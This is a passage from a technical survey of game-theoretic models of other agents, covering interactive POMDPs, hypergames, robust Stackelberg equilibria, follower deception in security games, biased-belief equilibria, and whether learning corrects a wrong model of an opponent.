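Interactive POMDPs include a way to revise an agent's models of others as an interaction continues, which networks of influence diagrams and II-MAIDs have no built-in way to do. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a problem in which an agent acts repeatedly in a world it sees only through unreliable observations. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible states of the world and updates it by Bayes' rule. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) extends this distribution to cover other agents' abilities, preferences and beliefs. If there are no other agents, the problem is an ordinary POMDP.

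In *Graphical Models for Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi, Zeng and Chen define nested models level by level. At level 0, an agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats the other agent's actions as noise. At each higher level, it has beliefs about both the physical state and the other agent's model, which is one level lower. An *intentional* model gives the other agent beliefs and preferences and assumes that it chooses optimally. A *subintentional* model is a rule for choosing actions, such as a simple automaton. An agent can assign probability to both kinds, so experience can make it more or less confident that the other is an agent.

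To update its beliefs, the agent uses each model to predict what the other agent will do. It also works out what the other agent may have observed and how that would change the other agent's beliefs. It then raises the probability of the states and models under which its own observation was likely.

In one example, two agents stand before two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Agent *i* hears which side the tiger growls from with 65% reliability, and agent *j* with 95% reliability. Agent *i* can also hear the doors creak, with 95% reliability. Suppose both sides are equally likely at first, and *j* opens the right-hand door after a single growl from the left. If *i* is sure which door *j* opened and why, it should put the probability that the tiger is on the left at 0.95, compared with only 0.65 if it had relied on its own hearing of the growl. Agent *i* can learn this much from *j*'s action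 only because it models what *j* knows and wants.

The drawback is that the number of models grows rapidly. In this example *j* has three actions and six possible observations, so two initial models can become as many as 2 × 18⁴ = 209,952 by the fifth step. Doshi and colleagues group models that are likely to produce the same behaviour and keep a fixed number of representatives. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) tracks a random sample of beliefs at each level, which makes the beliefs more manageable but does not reduce the number of policies to consider.

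Interactive POMDPs also avoid equilibrium. Doshi and colleagues object that a game may have several equilibria with no way for an agent to choose among them, and that an equilibrium policy may be a poor choice against someone who doesn't follow the same equilibrium. They prefer that the agent predict what the others will do and respond to that.

Foxabbott and colleagues see an advantage for II-MAIDs in that agents can disagree about the structure of the game, and not only about one another. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because in Doshi and colleagues' version an intentional model can give *j* its own beliefs about the effects of actions and the reliability of observations. The set of physical states, however, is the same for everyone.

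### Hypergames

Hypergames allow players to disagree about who is playing. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) describes a hypergame as a collection of perceived games, one for each player. A player's perceived game contains the players they think are involved, the actions they think each one has and how they think each one ranks the outcomes. The basic version uses rankings because it is often hard to put exact numbers on real outcomes.

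In a first-level hypergame, each player assumes that everyone else sees the same game it does. In a second-level hypergame, at least one player knows that others may see the situation differently. At the third level, players also have beliefs about how others see one another's games. The survey doesn't cover higher levels, citing evidence that people seldom reason any deeper.

For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who doesn't know about scissors will think that paper can't lose. An opponent who knows this can play scissors and win. Hypergame theorists call such an outcome *strategic surprise*.

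A *hypergame Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions that is a Nash equilibrium in every player's perceived game. One may not exist. Suppose F wrongly believes that S prefers Down whatever F does. The only equilibrium in F's perceived game is Down-Right, and the only one in S's is Up-Left, so no combination is an equilibrium in both. If each player plays its part of the equilibrium it perceives, the outcome is Up-Right. S gets 4, F gets 0, and neither expected the other's action.

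A later version, the *hypergame normal form*, adds probabilities. It lists several ways the opponent might play and averages them, weighting each by its probability. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player assigns probability 0.6 to an opponent who mixes all three moves equally, and 0.4 to one who has overlooked scissors and picks rock or paper with equal probability. The player then expects rock and paper with probability 0.4 each and scissors with probability 0.2, so it plays paper. Trencsenyi and colleagues reviewed 49 studies and found that few used this form, and that practical systems often relied on simplified hypergames.

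*Single-Leader-Multiple-Followers Stackelberg Security Game with Hypergame Framework* (Cheng, Chen and Hong, 2021) combines hypergames with commitment. A defender divides its resources among targets, and several attackers see the allocation before they act. The attackers are wrong about their own payoffs, and the defender knows this. It chooses the allocation that is best for it if every attacker best-responds according to the mistaken payoffs, with ties broken in the defender's favour. In another version, the defender also chooses the attackers' mistaken beliefs.

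The defender's calculation has the same form as Definition 19. For it to work, the defender's belief model must contain the utility functions that the attackers act on. A defender that instead used the payoffs the attackers actually receive could mispredict what they would do.

Cheng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of stability in such a game. An outcome is strategically stable if no player wants to change its action, and cognitively stable if no player has reason to doubt its picture of the game. A hypergame Nash equilibrium has both properties, because everyone does what the others expected.

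### What each formalism can express

The table describes the basic form of each formalism, and for II-MAIDs the version with limited depth.

| | Belief model | Network of influence diagrams | II-MAID | Interactive POMDP | Hypergame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is an agent** | A list without probabilities | Probabilities over agents and fixed rules | Probabilities over agents and fixed policies | Probabilities over intentional and subintentional models | A perceived set of players |
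| **What others want** | One utility function each | Probabilities over blocks with different utilities | Probabilities over MAIDs with different utilities | Probabilities over reward functions | One perceived ranking of outcomes each |
| **Kind of rationality** | First mover facing best responders | Best response, with possible departures from it | Best response | Optimal choice given beliefs, or a fixed rule | Best response in the perceived game |
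| **Game structure** | The same for everyone | Can differ between blocks | Can differ in variables, arrows and payoffs | Same physical states, but beliefs about how they change can differ | Players and actions can differ |
| **Depth** | One level | Any, including endless loops | Any finite depth | Any finite depth | Any finite depth, usually up to three |
| **Updating** | None | From observations within one game | From observations within one game | After every action and observation, including beliefs about others | None |

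## What a wrong belief about another's utility costs

S's belief about what F wants affects S's payoff only through the policy S chooses, so a mistake that leaves that choice unchanged does no harm. The harm from any other mistake depends on how F responds to the policy S chooses instead. In the running game, a tiny error can lower S's payoff more than getting F's preferences exactly backwards.

### A large error and a small one

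Suppose S believes that F would answer Up with Right and Down with Left, the reverse of what F would do. S expects 4 from Up and 1 from Down, so it plays Up. F answers Left, and S gets 2. With an accurate belief and pure policies, S would have played Down and got 3, so the mistake lowers its payoff by 1. A best responder that ignores F's goals would also get 2.

S has more to lose if it can mix. S gains by raising *p* as long as F plays Right, so S's best policy is *p* = 1/2, where F is indifferent. Under optimistic selection, F still plays Right and S gets 3.5.

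Suppose F's payoff from Up-Left is really 1.1 instead of 1. When *p* is one half, Left is worth 0.55 to F and Right is worth 0.5, so F plays Left and S gets 1.5. That is less than S would get with reversed beliefs or without commitment. If S plays Up with probability 0.45 instead, Left is worth 0.495 to F and Right is worth 0.55, so F plays Right and S gets 3.45. This is 0.05 less than S would get at one half if F played Right, but F will keep playing Right as long as Up-Left is worth less than about 1.22 to it.

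The table shows S's payoff from four policies, depending on what Up-Left is really worth to F.

| S's policy | Worth 0.9 | Worth 1 | Worth 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up with probability 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 or 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Up with probability 0.45 | 3.45 | 3.45 | 3.45 |
| Always Down | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Always Up | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Errors in the other direction do S little harm. If Up-Left is worth 0.9 to F, S could have raised *p* to 0.526 before F switched, so S misses out on 0.026 by choosing one half.

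Because of this asymmetry, S should be cautious even if it cares only about its average payoff. Suppose S thinks that F's switching point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55. Within that range, raising *p* by 0.01 adds 0.01 to S's payoff but also makes F 10 percentage points more likely to switch to Left, which would lower S's payoff by 2. S should therefore set *p* to 0.45, the lowest possible switching point.

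### Commitments that depend on a tie

*Pure or Unstable* shows that this fragility is typical of mixed commitments. It calls a strong Stackelberg equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response to the leader's commitment that gives the leader less. One of its examples uses exactly F's payoffs. If the leader gets *a* and *b* in the first row of the table and *c* and *d* in the second, an optimal commitment to mix the rows equally is stable only if

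*a* − *b* + *c* − *d* = 0.

For S this sum is 2 − 4 + 1 − 3 = −4, so its best commitment is unstable. S loses 2 (half of 4) if F breaks the tie the other way.

In the general theorem, the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from any continuous distribution. With probability 1, the leader then has a single best commitment, which is either pure or unstable. If the follower's payoffs are random too, the best commitment is stable whenever it is pure.

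As long as the follower's response stays the same, the leader's expected utility is linear in the leader's own probabilities, so it is highest at a corner of the region of policies that produce that response. A corner that isn't a pure policy lies on the border with another region, so a different response is equally good for the follower there. The commitment is stable only if the leader gets the same payoff from both responses, which has probability zero when payoffs are random.

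The possible loss is usually not negligible either. If the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between −*W* and *W*, the probability that its best commitment is mixed *and* risks losing at most *h* is at most a constant times *h*/*W*.

Mixing can still be a good idea. Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir had already shown that in almost all games the leader can get as close as it likes to its optimistic payoff, even if the follower breaks ties against it. For example, S can get 3.499 by playing Up with probability 0.499. But the closer S gets to the tie, the smaller the error about F's payoffs that would ruin the plan, so S has to decide how large an error its plan should tolerate.

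### Allowing for responses that are nearly best

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, build such a margin into the definition of the leader's choice. The leader assumes that the follower may choose any action whose expected utility is less than δ below that of the best one, and that it will choose whichever of these is worst for the leader. In a *δ-robust Stackelberg equilibrium*, the leader picks the policy that maximises

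min over *j* in BR_δ(*s*) of E[U | *s*, *j*],

where BR_δ(*s*) is the set of actions within δ of the follower's best response to *s*. The set excludes actions that are exactly δ worse than the best one. This detail guarantees that an equilibrium exists for every positive δ. If the set included those actions, the leader could face a problem with no best policy, as happens under pessimistic selection.

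In the running game, Right is better than Left for F by 1 − 2*p*. S can therefore rely on Right if 1 − 2*p* is at least δ, and the highest *p* that satisfies this is (1 − δ)/2. With δ = 0.1, S plays Up with probability 0.45 and gets 3.45, as in the cautious policy from before.

How much a leader has to give up depends on how firmly it can steer the follower. Gan and colleagues measure this with the *inducibility gap*, written Δ. It is the largest number such that, for every action of the follower, the leader has some policy that makes that action better than all the others by at least Δ. With both players' utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they prove that for any δ smaller than Δ,

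robust payoff ≥ optimistic payoff − δ/Δ.

The proof constructs a suitable policy by mixing two others. The leader follows its optimistic policy with probability 1 − δ/Δ, and with probability δ/Δ it follows the policy that most strongly favours the response it wants. Under the mixture, that response is better for the follower than any other by at least δ, so no other action is within the margin.

S can play Up to make Left better than Right by 1, or Down to make Right better than Left by 1, so Δ = 1. S's payoffs run from 1 to 4, so in the original units the theorem limits its loss to 3δ, while the actual loss is δ/2. But if δ exceeds 1, S can't be sure of getting Right even if it always plays Down. The most it can guarantee itself then drops from 3 to 2, and it gets that 2 by always playing Up. Gan and colleagues note that such sudden drops can occur once δ reaches Δ.

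The guarantee holds regardless of why the follower falls short of the best response. The follower may have misread the leader's policy or failed to find its best action, or the leader may be wrong about the follower's utilities. If the leader's belief about each of the follower's payoffs is off by at most *e*, then the follower's true best action will look at most 2*e* worse to the leader than the action the leader believes is best for the follower. A δ slightly above 2*e* therefore covers the error. The leader could instead estimate how likely the follower is to make each mistake, which can give a less cautious answer but requires the leader to know more.

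The leader can't rely on the obvious shortcuts of using the optimistic policy anyway or assuming that the follower might do anything. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which both give the leader at least a quarter of the utility scale less than the robust policy does. In the running game with δ = 0.1, the optimistic policy gives S 1.5 in the worst case, the policy that assumes the follower might do anything gives it 2, and the robust policy gives it 3.45.

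The drawback is that, with one follower, even approximating the robust policy closely is NP-hard, whereas a computer can find the optimistic policy efficiently. The running time of the paper's method roughly doubles with each additional action the follower has, so the method is practical when the follower has few actions.

### Wrong payoffs in a patrol game

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, 2017) measured the cost of wrong beliefs about payoffs in a larger game. A leader moves two patrols around a network while an intruder tries to cross it and reach one of three targets, worth 5, 10 and 3 to the intruder. The leader gets 1 for catching the intruder.

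They computed leader policies that allowed for different amounts of uncertainty about the intruder's payoffs. They then changed the values of the three targets, let the intruder best-respond under the new values, and recorded the leader's worst result.

| Size of the uncertainty interval | Leader's expected payoff | Worst payoff, errors up to 1 | Worst payoff, errors up to 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
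| 0 | 0.842 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.758 | 0.616 | 0.526 |
| 2 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.417 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 40 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

A leader that treats its beliefs as certain expects 0.842 but can get as little as 0.474 if those beliefs are off by up to 1. As in the running game, larger errors don't reduce this further. A leader that uses an interval of 4 expects less but gets 0.667 in every test.

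A leader with too little caution can do worse than one with none. With an interval of 2, the leader gets what it expects if the errors are no larger than 1, but with larger errors it can get 0.417, less than a leader that ignores uncertainty. These numbers suggest that the size of an interval is its full width, in which case an interval of 2 protects the leader only against errors of up to 1 in either direction. Too much caution also lowers the leader's payoff, to only 0.5 with an interval of 40. These figures come from a single game, so the best interval could be quite different in others.

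Kroer and colleagues also studied opponents that look only a few moves ahead and judge the resulting positions by rough estimates. In a simple poker game, the follower looked one move ahead, and its estimates contained random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. A leader that knew these estimates almost exactly could win 1.42 on average. This fell to 1.33 with an uncertainty interval of 0.5, 0.61 with an interval of 1, and zero with an interval of 2. Moderate caution thus reduced the leader's winnings only a little here, but extreme caution removed the whole advantage of understanding its opponent.

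### When an accurate belief is best

In all these examples, S would have done at least as well with an accurate belief, apart from the problem of ties. The same is true in any game that S and F play once, if F best-responds to S's policy. Let *r*(*s*) be F's actual response to policy *s*, and let V(*s*) = E[U | *s*, *r*(*s*)] be S's actual expected utility from that policy.

1. S's belief determines which policy S chooses. It has no effect on *r*(*s*), which depends only on *s* and on what F really wants.
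2. If S's belief is accurate, S predicts *r*(*s*) correctly for every policy. It therefore chooses a policy *s*\* for which V(*s*\*) is at least as high as V(*s*) for every other *s*.
3. If S's belief is wrong, S chooses some policy *s*′ and gets V(*s*′), which cannot exceed V(*s*\*).

The second step can fail if F has several best responses, because an accurate utility function doesn't tell S which one F will choose. Suppose F always breaks ties in favour of Left. An S with an accurate belief and optimistic selection plays Up with probability one half and gets 1.5. An S that wrongly believes Up-Left is worth 1.1 to F plays Up with probability 0.476. F then strictly prefers Right, and S gets 3.476. The wrong belief helps because it happens to make S cautious. S would not need it if its selection rule matched the way F breaks ties.

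The proof also requires S to choose once and carry out its policy, and F to best-respond according to its true utility function. F's response must depend on S's policy and not on S's beliefs. If F is itself a first mover, S can do better by failing to see that F is an agent, because F's policy doesn't follow S's. Mistakes about F's utility can also help S when one of the other conditions fails.

### Plans that the leader revises

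A leader that announces a plan and later replaces it may do better with a wrong belief. *When the Correct Model Fails* (Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li, 2025) studies a leader and a follower that jointly control a system over several steps. Each wants to keep the system close to a target with little effort of its own.

In one example, the state of the system is a number *x* that starts at 7.6 and changes according to

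*x*_{t+1} = 1.7*x*_t + 1.4*u*_L + 0.5*u*_F,

where *u*_L and *u*_F are the two players' actions. At each step the leader pays 16*x*² + 17*u*_L² and the follower pays 7*x*² + 19*u*_F², and each also pays for the final state. The leader announces its actions for all five steps and the follower best-responds. After three steps the leader makes a new plan for the last two, and the follower responds again.

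Suppose the leader wrongly believes that the follower's cost is 8*x*² + 9*u*_F², which underestimates the follower's cost of effort. The leader keeps this belief throughout, yet its own total cost is about 7% lower than with an accurate belief.

| | Accurate belief | Wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before the new plan | 1,443.2 | 1,227.7 |
| Cost after the new plan | 50.7 | 162.9 |
| Total | 1,493.9 | 1,390.6 |

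The leader with the wrong belief announces that it will put in much less effort, because it expects the follower to do most of the work. The follower believes the announcement and works much harder to compensate. After three steps, the leader drops the rest of its plan and does more itself.

The published actions also imply that if the leader had kept to its original plan, its total cost would have been about 1,650 with the accurate belief and about 1,920 with the wrong one. The accurate belief is therefore better for a leader that carries out its plan, as the proof requires. The wrong belief helps here because the follower responds to a plan the leader later abandons. A follower that foresaw the change would presumably respond differently.

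The other version of the game removes this kind of surprise. The leader uses a rule that bases each action on the current state, and it has no reason to change the rule later. But it chooses the rule for each step with its rules for all later steps held fixed, so it can't commit to being passive throughout. In the example, the leader's total cost is 347.2 with an accurate belief and 299.4 if it greatly overestimates how much the follower cares about the state. With the overestimate, the leader does almost nothing at any step and leaves the work to the follower, as if it had committed to being passive.

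Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues prove that some wrong belief does better than the correct one whenever the leader's step-by-step rules are not the best set of rules overall. They allow the leader to hold any belief about how the follower responds, even if no utility function could produce those responses, and they assume without proof that a belief with the required effect exists. In their numerical examples, however, the wrong beliefs are about the follower's costs.

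Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues ran sets of 1,000 simulations of two vehicles trying not to collide, where the follower might track the leader, avoid it or ignore it. When the follower tracked or avoided the leader, a wrong belief about the follower sometimes gave the leader the lowest cost. When the follower ignored the leader, the accurate belief always did. On average, the accurate belief came closest to the lowest cost in every case, and wrong beliefs were often far from it. A leader that doesn't know which wrong belief would help it should therefore still try to form an accurate one.

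### Followers who misrepresent what they want

If S learns about F's goals from F's behaviour, and F knows this, F may act as if it wanted something else. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a ranger who can patrol one of two areas and a poacher who attacks one of them. The poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B, depending on black-market prices. Each cell gives the ranger's payoff, then type A's, then type B's.

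| | Poacher attacks area 1 | Poacher attacks area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ranger patrols area 1** | 1, −1, −1 | −1, 1/3, 1 |
| **Ranger patrols area 2** | −1, 3, 1 | 0.99, −1, −1 |

Against type A, the ranger should patrol area 1 with probability 3/4. Both areas are then worth 0 to the poacher. If the poacher breaks the tie in the ranger's favour, it attacks area 1 and the ranger gets 1/2. Against type B, the ranger should patrol each area half the time, and gets 0.

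A type A poacher can do better by behaving like type B until the ranger believes he is type B. The ranger then patrols each area half the time. The poacher attacks area 1 and gets 1 instead of 0, while the ranger gets 0 instead of 1/2.

The ranger can prevent this by keeping the same patrols but spending very slightly more time in area 1 when a poacher behaves like type B. This breaks type B's tie between the areas against the ranger, who is the leader, so type B prefers to attack area 2. The change lowers the ranger's payoff against a real type B by 0.005. A type A poacher pretending to be type B would now have to attack area 2 as well, for a payoff of −1/3, so it has no reason to pretend. The ranger gets 0.2475 on average, compared with 0 if it ignores the deception.

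In another example, a leader that ignores deception gets an arbitrarily small fraction of what it could have had. But Gan and colleagues prove that when a deceptive follower has many possible types, even finding a roughly optimal policy for the leader is NP-hard. If followers were honest, the leader could solve the problem separately for each type.

F has a reason to deceive S in the running game too, if S can mix. When F is honest, S plays Up with probability one half and F gets 0.5. F could instead act as though Up-Left were worth 19 to it, by switching to Left whenever *p* exceeds 0.05. S would then commit to playing Up with probability 0.05, which would give S 3.05 and F 0.95. F would respond with Right, which it really does prefer, so it would lose nothing by pretending once S had committed. It would lose something earlier if S tried out other policies while learning, because F would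 sometimes have to answer Left when it preferred Right. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) studies which outcomes a follower can bring about in this way. In one of its examples, the follower gets 1 by lying and α by being honest, where α can be any number from 0 up to 1.

A leader sometimes benefits from being deceived about the follower's utility. Gan and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. A leader who knows these payoffs will defect, because the follower will defect whatever the leader does, and both get −2. If the follower convinces the leader that it values mutual cooperation at 1, the leader commits to cooperating, the follower cooperates too, and both get −1.

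This works only if the follower keeps acting on the false payoffs after the leader has committed, even though it would gain 1 by defecting. The leader correctly predicts how the follower will respond despite being wrong about what it wants.

### Biased beliefs that others can see

A wrong belief can also help the player who holds it by changing what others do. In *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, Heller and Winter (2020) represent a bias as a function that takes the other player's real policy and returns the policy that the biased player perceives. Each player best-responds to the policy it perceives. In equilibrium, neither player could raise its real payoff by having a different bias.

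For example, suppose two firms compete on quantity, the price is 1 minus their total output, and production is free. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. Now suppose the first firm is convinced that its rival will produce nothing, perhaps because it thinks the rival's costs are too high. It then produces 1/2, as a monopolist would.

| Second firm | Its output | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
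|---|---|---|---|
| Knows about the bias and adapts | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Doesn't know and produces as before | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/18 |
| Has the same bias | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The bias raises the first firm's profit above 1/9 only in the first row. Heller and Winter accordingly require the biased player to be committed to acting on its bias and the other player to best-respond to the resulting behaviour. In the one-shot proof, F's response depends on S's policy alone, so S could get the same benefit by committing to the policy directly. A bias is valuable to a player that cannot commit in any other way.

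The bias hurts the second firm in this example, but it can help both firms when they compete on price. A firm that overestimates its rival's price charges more, and the rival then raises its own price too. Heller and Winter find that this kind of wishful thinking, where each player believes the other is acting more favourably than it is, occurs in every equilibrium of their model for two broad classes of games. In the first, a player's best response to more generous behaviour is to be more generous too, as in price competition. In the second, it is to be less generous, as when firms compete on quantity. In less common games, where one player responds in the first way and the other in the second, the players are pessimistic instead.

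Biases of this kind can't help S in the running game because Up is dominant for S, and Heller and Winter prove that biased beliefs do not change the set of equilibrium outcomes if either player has a dominant action. The biases in their model concern only what the other player does, not whether its policy depends on S's.

One interpretation of Heller and Winter's results is that biases spread because newcomers imitate successful people, and people are more successful when their biases influence others in their favour. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, among others, used the same evolutionary approach to study which preferences survive, and Heller and Winter apply it to beliefs. Another interpretation is that a player with accurate beliefs sends a biased agent to play for it. Neither interpretation assumes that people choose their own biases, but both require the other side to be able to recognise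 the bias. All the results still hold if the probability of recognition is close to 1, but only some hold if recognition is unlikely.

The evidence is indirect. Heller and Winter cite experiments in which people tend towards wishful thinking, to a degree that varies with the setting, and others in which people cooperate more in the first class of games than in the second. They acknowledge that direct evidence of persistent biased beliefs is very difficult to find outside the laboratory, because researchers rarely have access to the private information people base their beliefs on.

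## Whether experience corrects a wrong belief model

S loses more from a wrong belief if it never finds out that the belief is wrong. Suppose S and F play the running game repeatedly. In each round, S commits to Up or Down, F sees the commitment and moves, and S sees F's move. S considers only the current round and makes the commitment that is best under its belief model. It keeps the model as long as F moves as predicted, and replaces it otherwise.

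### Errors that last

If S wrongly believes that F is a device stuck at Left, S plays Up, expects Left and sees Left. This repeats every round, so S never learns that Down would bring Right. If S instead mistakes a device stuck at Left for an agent, S plays Down, expects Right and sees Left, which refutes the belief in a single round. Over 100 rounds, S loses 100 from the first error but only 1 from the second if S then switches to Up.

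This asymmetry depends on where the device is stuck.

| S believes F is | F really is | S plays | S expects | S sees | The error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A device stuck at Left | An agent | Up | Left | Left | Lasts |
| An agent | A device stuck at Left | Down | Right | Left | Fails at once |
| A device stuck at Right | An agent | Up | Right | Left | Fails at once |
| An agent | A device stuck at Right | Down | Right | Right | Lasts |

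In the last row, S gets 3 in every round and never learns that Up would give it 4. In general, a wrong belief persists when an agent acts on it and observes what the belief led it to expect, because the agent never tests what the belief implies about other actions.

The same condition applies to beliefs about what F wants. If S believes that F likes Left for its own sake, S plays Up and sees Left, so the error lasts. If S believes that F wants S to do well, S plays Up and expects Right but sees Left, so it notices the error. With mixed policies, if S believes that F switches to Left once *p* exceeds *t*, S sets *p* = *t*. F actually switches at 1/2. If *t* is higher than that, S is too bold, and it notices its mistake when F plays Left. If *t* is lower, S is too cautious, but F plays Right as expected, so the error lasts and S gets 3 + *t* instead of 3.5 for as long as the game goes on.

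S also can't tell from a refutation which part of its model is wrong. After seeing Left in reply to Down, S can take F off its list, or keep F there with a utility function that favours Left. Either way, S plays Up and correctly predicts Left from then on, so further play won't show which change was right. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of such models in AI research, lists revising them among the open problems.

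### Self-confirming and Berk-Nash equilibrium

In a self-confirming equilibrium (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993), every player does what is best given its beliefs. Those beliefs are correct about the consequences of the actions players actually take, but can be wrong about everything else. Nash equilibrium requires beliefs to be correct about the other actions too.

In the first row of the table, for example, F's strategy is to play Left after Up and Right after Down, but S believes that F would play Left after either move. Up is S's best move given this belief, and F does answer it with Left. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because S's best response to F's real strategy is Down. The outcome is the same as in a Nash equilibrium where F really would answer Down with Left, so someone who only ever sees Up and Left can't tell the two cases apart.

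Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extend the idea to players who may not even consider the truth possible. Each player has a set of hypotheses about what it will observe after each of its actions. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player does what is best given some belief, and that belief puts all its weight on the hypotheses that fit best. For a player without private information, the misfit of hypothesis θ is

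K(σ, θ) = Σ_x σ(x) Σ_y Q(y | x) ln [ Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x) ],

where σ(x) is the probability that the player takes action *x*, Q(y | x) is the true probability of then observing *y*, and Q_θ(y | x) is the probability according to θ. The measure comes from Bayes' rule, which in the long run drives the probability of every hypothesis with a higher K than the best one to zero. Actions that the player never takes have σ(x) = 0, so they don't count.

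Suppose S's hypotheses include both a device stuck at Left and an F that adapts. As long as S plays only Up, K is zero for both. One of S's hypotheses is true, but S sees no evidence that favours it, and the equilibrium is self-confirming.

Now suppose that S only considers devices that play Left with some fixed probability *q*. Even experiments won't correct S's model. If someone makes S play Down in half of all rounds, F will play Left half the time, and the best-fitting hypothesis is *q* = 1/2. S concludes that the device is random and still prefers Up.

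If S can only think of F as an agent, it may never settle on one action. Let F be a device stuck at Left, and let S believe that F gives the best response to S's action with some fixed probability *b* and the other response otherwise. S estimates *b* by the share of rounds in which F gave the best response. Left is the best response only to Up, so this is the share of rounds in which S played Up. S expects 4 − 2*b* from Up and 1 + 2*b* from Down, so it plays Up when *b* is below 3/4 and Down when *b* is above it. Playing Up raises the estimate and playing Down lowers it, so S keeps switching. In the long run S plays Up in three quarters of the rounds, expects 2.5 from each action and gets 1.75 on average, though it would get 2 by always playing Up. S could detect the error by comparing F's replies to Up with its replies to Down, but it has no hypothesis in which F's reliability depends on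 S's action.

Esponda and Pouzo have a similar example. A monopolist can charge 2 or 10, and sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one. It considers only straight demand lines that are less steep than the true one. If it always charged 2, the best-fitting line would predict 10 sales at the high price, for a revenue of 100, compared with the 68 it earns at the low price. If it always charged 10, every best-fitting line would predict more revenue at the low price. In the only equilibrium, it charges 10 one time in 36, and each time earns 20 on average instead of 68.

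In another of their examples, the mistake is about how a student responds to feedback. An instructor praises or criticises the student after each performance, but the performances are independent of one another and of the feedback. The next performance is usually better after criticism, which mostly follows poor performances, and worse after praise, which mostly follows good ones. Despite having plenty of evidence about both actions, the instructor ignores this regression to the mean, wrongly concludes that criticism works and praise does harm, and ends up criticising even some above-average performances.

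Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the players' behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. But players who optimise exactly may be unable to reach some of these equilibria from any reasonable starting beliefs.

### False causal models

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies the same problem for a single agent with beliefs about a structural causal model. The agent intervenes on some variables, observes others and updates its beliefs. It is in a *steady state* if its action is optimal given its beliefs, counting the value of any information it expects to gain, and if what it then observes does not change those beliefs.

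Their two main examples match the two kinds of error in the running game. A tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because it believes that the sun wouldn't rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, as the tribe's model predicts, and only a missed ritual could show that the model is false. In the second example, a colonial governor pays a bounty for dead cobras and expects fewer snakes. People start breeding cobras for the money, many of the snakes escape, and the number of cobras goes up. In the numerical version, the governor expects the bounty to raise his utility from −2 to −1, but it falls to −5, so he changes his model and withdraws the bounty. He had overlooked one of the ways people could respond, which is closer to S's failure to list F than to the opposite mistake, but here experience corrects the error at once.

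Bayes' rule cannot update the agent's beliefs after such a surprise, because the agent gave the observation a probability of zero. Halpern and colleagues therefore also specify what the agent will believe after each possible surprise. A belief model would similarly need a fallback list for when F does something the current list rules out.

If chance plays no part and the agent's framework includes the true model, the agent always reaches a steady state, because each change of belief eliminates at least one of finitely many models. The agent's model in that steady state can still be false, like the tribe's.

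If chance does play a part, the agent may switch back and forth forever. In their example, an agent chooses between two actions that each succeed half the time. It is sure that one of them succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. If it keeps choosing one action, that action succeeds half the time, so the agent becomes convinced that the other is better and switches. Then the same thing happens with the other action.

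### When learning succeeds

Kalai and Lehrer proved the best-known positive result in 1993. Players repeat a known game forever, and each sees all past actions. Each player starts with a probability distribution over the strategies the others might follow throughout the repeated game, updates it by Bayes' rule, and always chooses what is best given its beliefs. The main requirement is a *grain of truth*, meaning that each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually follow. Play then eventually comes arbitrarily close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Players don't need to know one another's payoffs.

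Even a small prior weight on F's true strategy is enough to make S's predictions become accurate. If that weight is *w*, S gives any sequence of events at least *w* times its true probability. S's expected prediction errors, measured in the same way as K and added up over all rounds, therefore total at most ln(1/*w*). With *w* = 0.001 this limit is about 6.9, however long the game lasts, so the expected errors must shrink toward zero.

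Experience makes beliefs accurate only about what actually happens. Suppose S gives 99% probability to F being a device that always plays Left and 1% to the truth, which is that F adapts. S's beliefs then contain a grain of truth, but if S doesn't plan ahead, it will play Up forever and every prediction it makes about F will come true.

Planning ahead can change a player's best response in a repeated game. Suppose F can't see S's commitments and simply best-responds to S's action in the previous round. If S has learned this and has been playing Down, it can gain 1 by switching to Up for a round, but it then loses 2 in the next. S therefore keeps playing Down as long as it values the next round's payoff more than half as much as the current round's. S takes F's strategy as given, like any best responder, but still chooses the action it would choose as first mover.

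### The grain of truth problem

The requirement is hard to meet because each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs and must also be among the strategies that the others consider possible. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that meets it. Each strategy cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best reply is also in the set. If tit-for-tat is added, the best reply may lie outside the set.

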